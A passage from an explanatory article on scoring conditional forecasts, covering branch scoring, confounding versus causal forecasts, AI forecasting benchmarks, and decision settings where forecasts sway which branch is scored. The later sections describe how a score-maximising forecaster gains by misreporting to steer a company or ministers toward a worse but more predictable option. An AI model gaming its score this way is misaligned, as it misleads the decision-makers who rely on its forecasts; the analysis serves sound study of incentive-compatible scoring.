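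When either branch could still come true, the expected score is the average of the two branches' ordinary expected scores, weighted by the probability of each branch. An honest forecaster in the running example expects a score of 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.114. The forecaster in the earlier example who waited until July to see which bans had ended gets the same score, but the conditional forecaster makes the forecasts before knowing which bans will end.

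The value of c does not affect what a forecaster should report, but it can greatly affect the average score. Entering an annulled forecast as zero gives it a perfect Brier score. Someone who answers 50% to a hundred questions, of which only ten have their condition met, would then average 0.025 and appear very accurate. The evaluator should leave annulled forecasts out of both the total and the count. The resulting average is still proper because the number of scored questions depends on the conditions, not on what anyone reports.

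The proof assumes that the forecast does not affect r, so it fails if ministers read the forecast before deciding on the ban. An average over scored questions is also a poor way to compare forecasters who each picked their own conditions.

### The trouble with "not X, or Y"

An evaluator who wants to avoid discarding forecasts might use a rule from elementary logic to mark every if-then sentence true or false. The rule counts "if X then Y" as false only when X happens and Y does not, which makes the sentence equivalent to "not X, or Y".

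Suppose a forecaster gives the ban a 0.2 chance of ending and, if it ends, gives the price only a 0.1 chance of falling. To this forecaster, "if the ban ends, the price will fall" is a bad prediction. But the logician's version of it is true whenever the ban stays, so its probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The opposite sentence, "if the ban ends, the price will not fall", is also true whenever the ban stays, and has a probability of 0.98.

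This reading gives a probability of 1 − r(1 − q). When r is 0.2, the result lies between 0.8 and 1 whatever q is, so it mostly reflects how unlikely the condition was. If q is 0.1, a forecaster who reports that correct conditional probability expects a Brier score of 0.67 from this evaluator, while one who reports 0.82 expects 0.15.

The opposite mistake is to count the forecast as wrong when the condition fails, which amounts to scoring "X and Y". In the running example, where q is 0.7, the best report for the same sentence depends entirely on what the evaluator does when the ban stays:

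| If the ban stays, the evaluator counts the sentence as | Best report for "if the ban ends, the price will fall" |
|---|---|
| True | 0.94 |
| False | 0.14 |
| Void | 0.70 |

A theorem from the 1970s shows that, except in trivial cases, no plain event has a probability that always equals P(Y given X). The third value, "void", is therefore hard to avoid, and an evaluator who asks a language model whether an if-then prediction "came true" should allow it as an answer.

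### Scoring all four combinations

The realised-branch rule leaves out of the score the 0.2, the forecaster's probability that the ban will end. An evaluator who also wants to test that number can score it as a plain forecast and add the result to the branch score. Alternatively, the evaluator can score the whole table from the start of the running example, which statisticians call a joint distribution, as a single forecast with four possible results.

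With the log score, scoring the condition and the branch separately gives the same total as scoring the cell that combines them. The probability of each cell is the probability of the condition's result times the probability of the outcome in that branch, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the ban stays and the price does not fall, the forecaster gets ln 0.8 for the condition and ln 0.9 for the branch, which add up to ln 0.72.

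The Brier score does not split this way. Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, which sums the squared errors over every category, allows a like-for-like comparison. In the same case, the condition scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the branch scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, for a total of 0.10, but the four-cell score is 0.14² + 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.28² = 0.108.

| What happens | Log: condition + branch | Log: four cells | Brier: condition + branch | Brier: four cells |
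|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban ends, price falls | −1.966 | −1.966 | 1.46 | 1.268 |
| Ban ends, no fall | −2.813 | −2.813 | 2.26 | 1.428 |
| Ban stays, price falls | −2.526 | −2.526 | 1.70 | 1.388 |
| Ban stays, no fall | −0.329 | −0.329 | 0.10 | 0.108 |

Both versions of the Brier score are proper, but they weight errors differently. Suppose the forecaster gives the condition its correct probability, r, but is off by d in the "ban ends" branch. Adding the separate scores makes the expected penalty for that error 2rd². In the four-cell version, each of the two cells in that branch is off by only rd, so the penalty is 2r²d², or r times as large. If the condition has a 5% chance, the four-cell penalty is a twentieth of the penalty from adding the separate scores.

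This can change who wins. Suppose the numbers in the running example are the real chances. Ana has the condition right at 0.2 but says that the price has only a 0.4 chance of falling if the ban ends. Ben puts the condition at 0.3 and has both branches right. Their expected penalties, compared with a perfect forecaster, are:

| Rule | Ana (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) | Ben (0.3, 0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, condition + branch | 0.036 | 0.020 |
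| Brier, four cells | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Log, either way | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Only the four-cell Brier score puts Ana ahead, although Ben is the better guide to what a repeal would do.

The log score is therefore simpler to use when an answer includes a probability for the condition, provided the forecaster accepts its heavy penalty for confident mistakes. An evaluator who prefers the Brier score should score the condition and the realised branch separately. Publishing the two scores separately makes sense in either case, because readers need different parts of the forecast. Someone deciding whether to lift the ban needs good branch forecasts and has little use for the condition's probability of 0.2, while a trader who only wants to predict the price needs all three numbers.

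### What unlikely conditions cost

The factor r in the proof leaves the best report unchanged but weakens the incentive to find it. If a branch has a 5% chance, an error of 0.3 in its forecast adds 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045 to the expected Brier score. On a plain question, the same error would add 0.09, and an error of about 0.07 would add 0.0045. A forecaster with limited time therefore has little reason to think hard about the unlikely branch, even though it may be the branch a planner cares about most.

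An evaluator can restore the incentive by multiplying scores on that branch by 20. The scoring is still proper if the multiplier comes from someone else's estimate of r, fixed beforehand. A multiplier based on the forecaster's own r would give the forecaster a reason to misstate it. Multiplying the scores doesn't add evidence, because the evaluator can still score the branch only one time in twenty. Each of those scores also moves the total 20 times as much.

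The shortage of evidence is harder to fix. If a thousand pairs each have a condition with a 10% chance of coming true, only about 100 "if yes" forecasts can be scored. Sorting those into ten groups to check calibration leaves about ten forecasts per group. For events with a real chance of 70%, the observed frequency in a group that small has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Some branches are never tested. One of the first pairs on Metaculus was about whether the Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt. There was no default, so nobody's "if yes" forecast received a score.

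The other 900 scores in the example come from the "if no" side, where the forecast is usually close to the plain probability. They dominate the overall average, so a forecaster can do well on it with no real grasp of the condition. The extreme case is someone who ignores the condition and enters the plain probability in both boxes. This costs them

r(1 − r)(q₁ − q₀)²

in expected Brier score, where q₁ and q₀ are the correct forecasts for the two branches. The cost is greatest when the condition is a coin toss, and it grows with the square of the gap between the branches. In the running example it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.0576, the difference between 0.1716 and 0.114.

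With about 60 pairs like the export ban, the expected score difference between the honest conditional forecaster and the one who ignores the condition would be two standard errors. Reaching that threshold would take about 1,100 pairs like the Bing one, because the community's two forecasts were only 12 points apart and ignoring the condition would worsen the expected score by at most 0.0036. The Conditional Cup had about 60 questions in total. A tournament of that size can reveal skill at conditional forecasting only if its conditions have a real chance of going either way and make a large difference to the outcome.

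Evaluators can control how likely each branch is to be tested by choosing the condition's threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. Each model first forecasts the top score, six months ahead, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. It then forecasts the risks assuming the score is above or below its own median forecast. Because the threshold is its median, the model considers each branch equally likely to come true and be tested.

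Conditional forecasts of very unlikely outcomes are hard to score. The four models' median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47% in September 2026. When each model assumed an index score at its own 75th percentile, the forecast rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. Someone who believes 0.67% but reports 0.47% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.000004, so no realistic number of questions would show which figure was better. A condition that specifies one exact index score will also hardly ever be met exactly.

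### How AI systems do on conditional questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the fullest published test of AI systems on related events, gave 17 language models 1,000 questions, half of which were "combination" questions. Each combination question paired two ordinary questions from the same source and asked for the probability of each of the four possible combinations of outcomes. For the export ban, the right answer would be 0.14, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.72. This format tests the joint distribution, but it also lets readers calculate the conditional forecasts. For example, dividing 0.14 by 0.20, the sum of the first two probabilities, gives 0.7.

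The researchers did not put these questions to people. They took each person's forecasts for the two separate events and multiplied them, as if the events were independent. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, a set of conference slides, updated the results after more questions had resolved:

| Brier score | Standard questions, 2024 | With combinations, 2024 | Standard questions, 2025 | With combinations, 2025 |
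|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best model | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.130 |

Adding combination questions should improve scores, because exactly one of the four combinations happens. Someone who answers 25% to every combination question averages 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to every standard question. Human scores did improve, but the best models' scores got slightly worse. With these questions included, the superforecasters' lead over the best model in 2024 grew from 0.018 to 0.051. Karger and colleagues point out that this lead is larger than the 0.031 gap between Claude 3.5 and the much older Claude 2.1.

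The 2025 comparison understates the gap because it pools the combination questions with the 200 standard ones. With the standard questions removed, superforecasters score about 0.07 and GPT-4o, the best model in that comparison, scores about 0.13.

According to the slides, assuming independence put the humans at a disadvantage, but it can't have been a large one. In the running example, where the two events are strongly related, multiplying their separate probabilities (0.2 by 0.22 and so on) gives 0.044, 0.156, 0.176 and 0.624 for the four combinations. Each number is off by 0.096, which adds only 0.009 to the average Brier score per combination. Many of the pairs were probably much less related, since the benchmark drew them from large pools of questions, and multiplication is the correct method for unrelated events.

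The procedure may even have helped the humans. It guaranteed that their four numbers added up to 1 and agreed with their separate forecasts, whereas the models had to ensure this themselves. The models' poor results could therefore reflect bad arithmetic as much as bad judgement about how events are connected. Applying the same multiplication to the models' standard forecasts would have helped distinguish these explanations.

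ForecastBench seems to have dropped combination questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes a revised version with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions per round, the same number of standard questions as before, and no combinations. Epoch AI, which republishes the benchmark's results, also lists only those two types. So the July 2026 finding that AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench came from a test without the combination questions, on which models had done worst.

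Metaculus does not test bots on conditional questions either. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, Metaculus announced that the spring 2026 tournament would not include any, although its software for bot makers could now handle them. By default, the software reuses the bot's functions for ordinary questions. Metaculus (2026) again limited the summer tournament to yes/no, numeric, discrete and multiple-choice questions.

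The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute does not appear to have published the test. The account comes from Alexander, who spoke to people there but gives no scores, model names or sample questions. He writes that it looked like "some kind of weird misunderstanding", as if the models had not fully grasped the concept. Giving the joint probability, 0.14, instead of the conditional probability, 0.7, would be a misunderstanding of that kind, but Alexander does not say what the models got wrong.

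The finding is plausible and fits the older combination results, but it is second-hand and a year old, which is a long time for these systems. A newer result, from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), suggests that conditional wording alone does not make a recent model less accurate. Models forecast events in a computer strategy game, and adding an empty condition to the questions barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165 with it, 0.169 without). The benchmark's design includes questions that would score P(Y given X) directly, but the first release left them out.

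Alexander's contacts expected models to improve at conditional forecasting gradually rather than suddenly once the models grasped the idea. In November 2026, the contacts thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters, and would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The contacts were preparing a benchmark to measure this and expected results within a few months.

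## Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

An accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is deciding whether to bring about the condition. Suppose officials tend to lift the export ban when they expect a glut, and the glut would lower the price with or without the ban. The forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 could then both be accurate even if lifting the ban has no effect on the price.

A conditional forecast, P(Y given X), is the probability of outcome Y across all the futures in which condition X comes true, for whatever reason. A causal forecast, P(Y given do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make X true. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

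### A common cause that reverses the answer

In a hypothetical pandemic, half of a thousand cities have a severe outbreak and half have a mild one. Mask mandates help in every city, but city councils mostly adopt them when the outbreak is already severe.

| Outbreak | Mandate | Cities | Hospitals overflow in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe | No | 100 | 80 | 80% |
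| Mild | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild | No | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Hospitals overflow in 250 of the 500 cities with a mandate and in 160 of the 500 without one. If the forecaster knows nothing about a city's outbreak, the correct conditional forecasts are 0.50 with a mandate and 0.32 without. If every city had to adopt a mandate, hospitals would overflow in 60% of the severe outbreaks and 10% of the mild ones, which is 35% of all cities. If no city could adopt one, hospitals would overflow in 50% of cities. Mandates therefore lower the risk by 15 percentage points, even though the correct conditional forecast is 18 points higher with a mandate than without one.

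Statisticians call the severity of the outbreak a confounder because it affects both the condition and the outcome. Which forecast is more useful depends on who is using it. A medical supplier who hears that a distant city has adopted a mandate should use the 0.50, since the news suggests that the outbreak there is severe. A mayor considering a mandate needs to compare 0.35 with 0.50.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a legislated US pause on training the most advanced AI models. The model put the chance of an AI-caused disaster with over $1 billion in damages at 62% if the pause passed and 8% if it did not. It gave the legislation a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that only a major shock could get the pause passed and that the same shock might well involve the damage. It did not think the pause itself would cause disasters. FutureSearch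 considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast, but a legislator who read only the 62% and 8% figures would conclude that a pause was dangerous.

The outcome can also cause the condition. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing, which governments sign only because rising emissions have alarmed voters. The treaty would then be associated with higher emissions without causing them. Starting the outcome window after the condition's deadline, as in the repaired export-ban question, prevents the outcome from causing the condition, but a common cause can still affect both. In another of dynomight's examples, a billionaire who hates a company's chief executive buys the company, fires the executive and then wrecks the business. The share price falls after the firing, even though the executive was bad at the job.

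### What the realised-branch score rewards

The usual scoring method gives the better score to the forecaster whose numbers would mislead the mayor. Suppose three forecasters answer for all thousand cities, and for each city the evaluator scores only the forecast whose condition was met.

| Forecaster | If mandate | If no mandate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the conditional probabilities | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.234 |
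| Ignores the mandate | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.242 |
| Gives the causal probabilities | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.261 |

The forecaster who knows exactly what mandates do scores worst, behind one who ignores them. The score is proper, so it rewards the correct answer to the conditional question, even when the question in the prompt is causal. A model trained on these scores would learn to give the conditional answer to a causal question.

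Adding more cities does not help. Suppose mandates had no effect, and hospitals overflowed in 56% of severe outbreaks and 26% of mild ones. With the same pattern of adoption, hospitals would still overflow in 50% of cities with a mandate and 32% of those without. Every possible pair of forecasts would get the same average score as before, so these scores cannot show whether mandates work.

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, found the same problem in models that predict shop sales from tables and time series. Shops often cut prices when they expect strong demand, so low prices coincide with high sales for two reasons. If β is the true effect of price on sales, both measured in logarithms, a model fitted to past records learns

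β − δ × Var(ξ) / Var(log price),

where ξ is demand that the records don't capture and δ is how strongly shops cut prices in response to it. The second term is the confounding, and it doesn't shrink as the records accumulate.

On real sales data for snack crackers, Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error, but in 17% of cases it failed to predict that a 10% price rise would reduce sales. An econometric method designed to isolate the effect of price had a forecast error about a quarter higher but predicted a fall every time. The true size of each fall can't be measured from real records, so Hong and colleagues also used simulated sales. In the simulations, one change to the inputs cut another model's forecast error from 0.409 to 0.354 but raised its error in estimating the effect of price from 0.077 to 0.179. Choosing between the two versions by forecast accuracy would favour the one that was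 worse for setting prices. Unlike these models, language models can also draw on written knowledge of how prices work, but scoring them on forecast accuracy alone would likewise reward better forecasts even when their estimates of causal effects were worse.

### Playing the same game twice

To score a causal forecast directly, an evaluator has to see what happens after an intervention. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench-Sim, released in June 2026, makes this possible by replacing the real world with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Lee and colleagues run a game to turn 60, save it and give the forecaster a written report of about 300 lines, with maps, on each civilisation's cities, technologies, treasury and wars. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn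 240.

For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and let both versions play on, so that each has an outcome to score. In the pilots, the change was either switching a civilisation's government to Republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, forecast each outcome first without the change and then with it.

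Lee and colleagues measure the "intervention gain", which is how much closer the second forecast was to the edited game's outcome than the first. The average gain was positive for every model, from +0.029 to +0.057 for the Republic and from +0.013 to +0.062 for the gold. The models therefore tended to adjust their forecasts in the right direction.

A separate test on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, looks much less encouraging. An empty condition barely moved its Brier score from the baseline of 0.169, but conditioning on the real switch to a Republic raised it to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

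A model's score can get worse in the edited game even when its gain is positive. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 20% chance of passing 25 cities. In the original game the civilisation falls short, so the forecast scores 0.04. For the edited game, the model is told about the Republic and raises its forecast to 40%. This time the civilisation passes 25 cities, and the forecast scores 0.36, which is worse. But the unadjusted forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64 in the edited game, so the gain is 0.28. The gain compares two forecasts of the same game, while the rise from 0.04 to 0.36 compares forecasts of two different games, and the edited one was much harder to predict.

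Lee and colleagues don't report a gain for Opus 4.5, so it is unclear whether its 0.360 improved on its baseline forecasts. They interpret the result only as evidence that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". The gains of the other nine models are also weaker evidence than they look. If a model's baseline forecasts score badly in the edited game, it can get a positive gain by moving every answer closer to 50% whenever it is told of a change, even if it can't predict the change's effects.

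The paper presents these pilots as demonstrations rather than a fully powered benchmark. Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules and scripted computer opponents, so skill there may not carry over to human adversaries. Each question also resolves on a single playthrough, so the result depends heavily on chance. The paper suggests replaying each saved game many times with different random seeds and comparing the forecast with the frequency of the outcome, which would come close to measuring P(Y given do(X)).

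The first release has no P(Y given X) questions, which would draw on many unedited games. Such questions could show whether models can distinguish conditional forecasts from causal ones. A civilisation has to discover a technology before it can become a republic, so civilisations that become republics on their own may already be ahead, and their later success would partly reflect that lead. An edited save gives the Republic to a civilisation regardless of its position. A model that can distinguish them would therefore give different answers to the conditional and causal questions. Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, the gaps between plain, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both, but nobody has tested this yet.

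### Randomised experiments

Randomised experiments provide the same kind of check in the real world. If a coin toss decided which cities adopted a mandate, severe outbreaks would be about equally common in cities with and without one. Hospitals would overflow in about 35% of the cities with a mandate and 50% of those without, so the conditional and causal probabilities would match. The check requires comparing groups because each city can be observed only with a mandate or without one.

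*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests language models on such experiments. Economists often register a description of a study before running it. Vivalt gave these descriptions to models without web access and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. The results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The initial set had 39 papers, 37 of them reporting randomised studies, and the main analysis covered 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

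The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome being measured. Most effects in economics are small, so the comparison with simple guesses is more informative:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| No effect | 0.0400 |

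Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that of the better simple guess. Part of the remaining error is noise in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. On the effects for which Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 55% lower. The models were also reasonably well calibrated. For five of the six, the 80% ranges contained the reported effect between 75% and 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the oldest model, GPT-5.1.

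Some results may have leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the average-effect guess after Vivalt removed up to half the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. The selection of questions is a bigger limitation. Models wrote 14,103 questions from the study descriptions, and most had no clear match in the published results. The remaining studies were well documented, which may make them easier to forecast. They also concern things that researchers can randomise. A forecaster who predicts the effect of a cash grant on school attendance well may be much worse at predicting the effect of a national export ban.

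An evaluator with experimental data should score the difference between the two branches as well as each branch. If both forecasts are 10 points too high, the predicted effect is exactly right, but if one is 5 points too high and the other 5 points too low, the effect is off by 10. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate the answers of 59,508 people in a climate-psychology experiment across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions did, with errors only 7% larger on average, but their errors about the effects of the interventions were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

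A high correlation with the true effects isn't enough either. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the effects measured in 70 survey experiments, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and someone weighing a policy's benefits against its costs needs to know how large the effects are.

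### Conditioning on the common causes

Most policies will never have a randomised trial. The researchers Alexander interviewed at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested building causal forecasts out of conditional ones. The forecaster adds the likely common causes to the condition, gives a probability for each combination and averages the results:

P(Y given do(X)) = Σ P(Y given X and z) × P(z),

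where z runs over the possible states of the common causes. For the mandate, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35, the correct causal probability. The weights are the shares of severe and mild outbreaks among all cities. The ordinary conditional forecast averages the same 0.6 and 0.1 but uses the shares among cities that adopted a mandate, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

Ten yes/no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person about but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company already does something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works.

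Some common causes will be missing or badly measured. Suppose councils know how severe their outbreak is, but the forecaster has only a case count that classifies severity correctly in 80% of cities. Averaging over high and low case counts gives a 46% risk with a mandate and 37% without. This correction halves the mandate's apparent harm but still gets the direction of the effect wrong, and the mayor couldn't tell that from the numbers.

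dynomight, who dislikes the idea of adding variables to make a forecast causal, points out that the forecaster must include everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, and nothing that the condition influences. Adding every available variable would therefore not work. For example, including the number of infections a month after the mandate would hide much of the mandate's benefit, because the mandate works by reducing infections. An evaluator could score the individual conditional forecasts, although most combinations of variables would rarely occur. Good scores on all of them would still not show that the list of causes was complete.

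### Asking about a decision

A simpler approach is to tell the model to answer the causal question. Alexander's contacts were not enthusiastic about doing this with a one-line prompt, but FutureSearch offers a more elaborate version, a separate "decision" mode for choices the customer controls. *Decision*, the documentation for this mode, tells customers to keep conditional forecasts for things they will merely observe. In this mode, the customer lists 2 to 50 alternatives, such as a grant of $0, $300,000 or $2 million, and the model forecasts the outcome under each. The model is instructed to imagine advising the decision maker in person and to reason about what the choice would cause, not what it would reveal about the world.

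The alternatives in a decision forecast can include things that would never happen on their own. FutureSearch uses the example of replacing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of the votes. Someone making a conditional forecast would have to consider what could have led to his removal, whereas someone making a decision forecast simply imposes it.

The customer also has to specify the intervention. A public grant may attract other donors, while an anonymous one won't, so "the effect of the grant" has more than one correct value. The model's default assumptions are that the decision comes soon and that other people react realistically, but customers can replace them.

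FutureSearch says the method works when one specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Otherwise the model reasons about what would lead to the decision, which reintroduces confounding. Grants usually meet all four requirements, but a government's export ban does not, because many officials have a say and could restore the ban a month later. FutureSearch acknowledges it did not fix its own example of the AI pause.

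The company's evidence for the mode is its forecaster's record on ordinary questions and its own reading of the model's reasoning, which it judges to be as good as a great human adviser's. Neither shows that the predicted effects are the right size. Running the mode on registered experiments like Vivalt's before their results are public would test whether they are.

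## Forecasts that influence which condition comes true

A forecaster who advises on a decision also influences which of their forecasts the evaluator will score. Suppose ministers want lower prices and will lift the export ban if the forecaster gives a price fall a higher probability without the ban than with it. The forecaster believes the chance of a fall is 0.7 if the ban ends and 0.1 if it stays. If they report these numbers, the ministers lift the ban, the evaluator scores the 0.7, and the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If they report 0.05 instead of 0.7, the ministers keep the ban, the evaluator scores the honest 0.1, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster expects to score better by lying. The evaluator annuls the 0.05 on 1 July without ever comparing it with an outcome. The usual proof that honesty scores best does not apply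 here, because the forecast affects whether the condition comes true.

### The example of Othman and Sandholm

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in 2010. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) reworks their example for the Brier score, negated so that higher is better. A company can take option A, which has a 0.5 chance of success, or option B, which has a 0.25 chance. It asks for a forecast of each option's chance of success and takes the option with the higher forecast.

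| | Honest report | Misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for option A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Forecast for option B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Option the company takes | A | B |
| Real chance of success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Expected reward | −0.25 | −0.19 |

Any forecast below 0.25 for option A would have the same effect as 0.2. The misreport halves the company's chance of success but improves the forecaster's expected reward. The log score has the same flaw, with an expected score of −0.69 for the honest forecast and −0.56 for the misreport.

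The forecaster can gain from influencing which condition comes true because some branches are easier to predict than others. An honest forecast of q earns an expected score of −q(1 − q), which is worst at 0.5 and best near 0 or 1. The forecaster's incentive doesn't conflict with the decision maker's if the better option is also the more predictable one, as when the options have 0.9 and 0.5 chances of success. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case of conflict. The best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to end badly. With ten possible outcomes, an honest forecast for the best action earns an expected 0.1 on the paper's version of the Brier score, while an honest forecast for the bad action earns a perfect 1. A forecaster trying to maximize its score would therefore recommend the bad action.

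Markets that pay traders for improving on earlier forecasts create a different temptation, which is to steer the decision towards an option that earlier traders misjudged. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", which have one prediction market for each available action and cancel the markets for actions nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company using such a market to choose between solar and wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests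 in solar and the trader expects a reward of 2/9.

### Two kinds of correctness

Boeken and colleagues divide the correctness of a conditional forecast into two parts. A forecast is observationally correct if it gives the right probability for every branch that can still occur once the forecaster has issued it. It is counterfactually correct if it gives the right probability for every branch that can no longer occur. If F is the forecast, a is a branch and do(F) means issuing F, both require

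F(Y given a) = P(Y given a, do(F)).

Observational correctness requires this wherever P(a given do(F)) is above zero, and counterfactual correctness requires it wherever that probability is zero.

The misreport of 0.2 and 0.25 is observationally correct but counterfactually wrong. If the forecaster repeated it over a hundred such decisions, the company would take option B every time and succeed about 25 times, so an evaluator checking calibration would find nothing wrong.

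Under other decision rules, even the scored forecast can be false. Suppose the company takes option B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. Honest forecasts lead to option A and an expected reward of −0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to option B and a higher expected reward of −0.21, although B's real chance is 0.25.

### The impossibility theorem

Conditional forecasts solve one problem with plain forecasts. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast gives a wave of Covid-19 cases a probability above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. No plain forecast can be correct, because a forecast above one half leads to distancing, which prevents the wave, and any other forecast lets the wave happen. The conditional forecast that a wave will come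 without distancing but not with it is correct whatever policymakers do.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy, a property Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. The export-ban forecast would lack this property if traders read the 0.7 and sold their stock at once, since the forecast would then move the price directly. Boeken and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows which things influence which but not how strongly, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome.

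A correct forecast may exist, however, without being the one that earns the best score. The impossibility theorem says that if the evaluator does not know how the decision depends on the forecast, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee that an observationally correct forecast does best. Here an ordinary rule is one that looks only at the forecast for the realised branch and at what happened. Write S̄(F, P) for the expected score of forecast F when the outcome has distribution P, with higher scores better. The theorem assumes that:

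- P(Y given X, do(F)) = P(Y given X), which is forecast-invariance, with X standing for whichever branch occurs;
- the forecast either fixes the branch completely in every case under consideration, or always leaves every branch some chance;
- there are distributions P₀ and P₁ and a wrong forecast F̃ ≠ P₁ for which S̄(P₀, P₀) < S̄(F̃, P₁) < S̄(P₁, P₁).

Under these assumptions, the rule S is not observationally proper across all the ways in which the decision might depend on the forecast.

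Under the last assumption, a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy branch can score higher than an honest forecast of a hard one. The Brier score satisfies it with P₀ = 0.5 for the hard branch, P₁ = 0.25 for the easy branch and a false forecast F̃ = 0.4. The honest forecast of the hard branch then scores −0.25, the false forecast of the easy branch −0.21, and the honest forecast of the easy branch −0.19. The proof uses a decision-maker who takes the easy branch only if the forecast for it is exactly F̃, and otherwise takes the hard one. An honest forecaster therefore scores S̄(P₀, P₀), while one who reports F̃ gets the higher S̄(F̃, P₁). If every branch must have some chance of being chosen, the decision-maker follows this rule half the time and chooses at random the other half. The false report still scores higher if the random choice does not favor the easy branch too often, and with the Brier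 numbers above it scores higher however the random choice is made.

The theorem shows that a proper score is not enough to rule out a reason to lie if the evaluator knows nothing about how the decision is made. It does not show that every adviser has such a reason, since nobody chooses an energy source only when a forecast equals exactly 40%. Othman and Sandholm had already covered the most natural decision rule, taking the option that looks best. According to the summary of their result in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), no symmetric scoring rule leads a single forecaster to reveal the best option under this decision rule. A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which one the decision-maker wants.

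### Paying the forecaster for good results

One solution is an asymmetric scoring rule that gives the forecaster a share of the decision-maker's utility, the value the decision-maker puts on the outcome. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the honest report in Othman and Sandholm's example earns an expected 0.5 and the misreport 0.25. The decision-maker has to state beforehand what each outcome is worth and then measure it. Hudson notes that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change what the decision-maker values or their ability to report it honestly.

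A plain share gives no reward for accuracy. Any forecast that ranks option A above option B earns the same 0.5, including 0.99 and 0.01. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the decision-maker can do better by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and a forecaster who reports p receives 2p shares for p² dollars. If the real chance is q, the expected profit is

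2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

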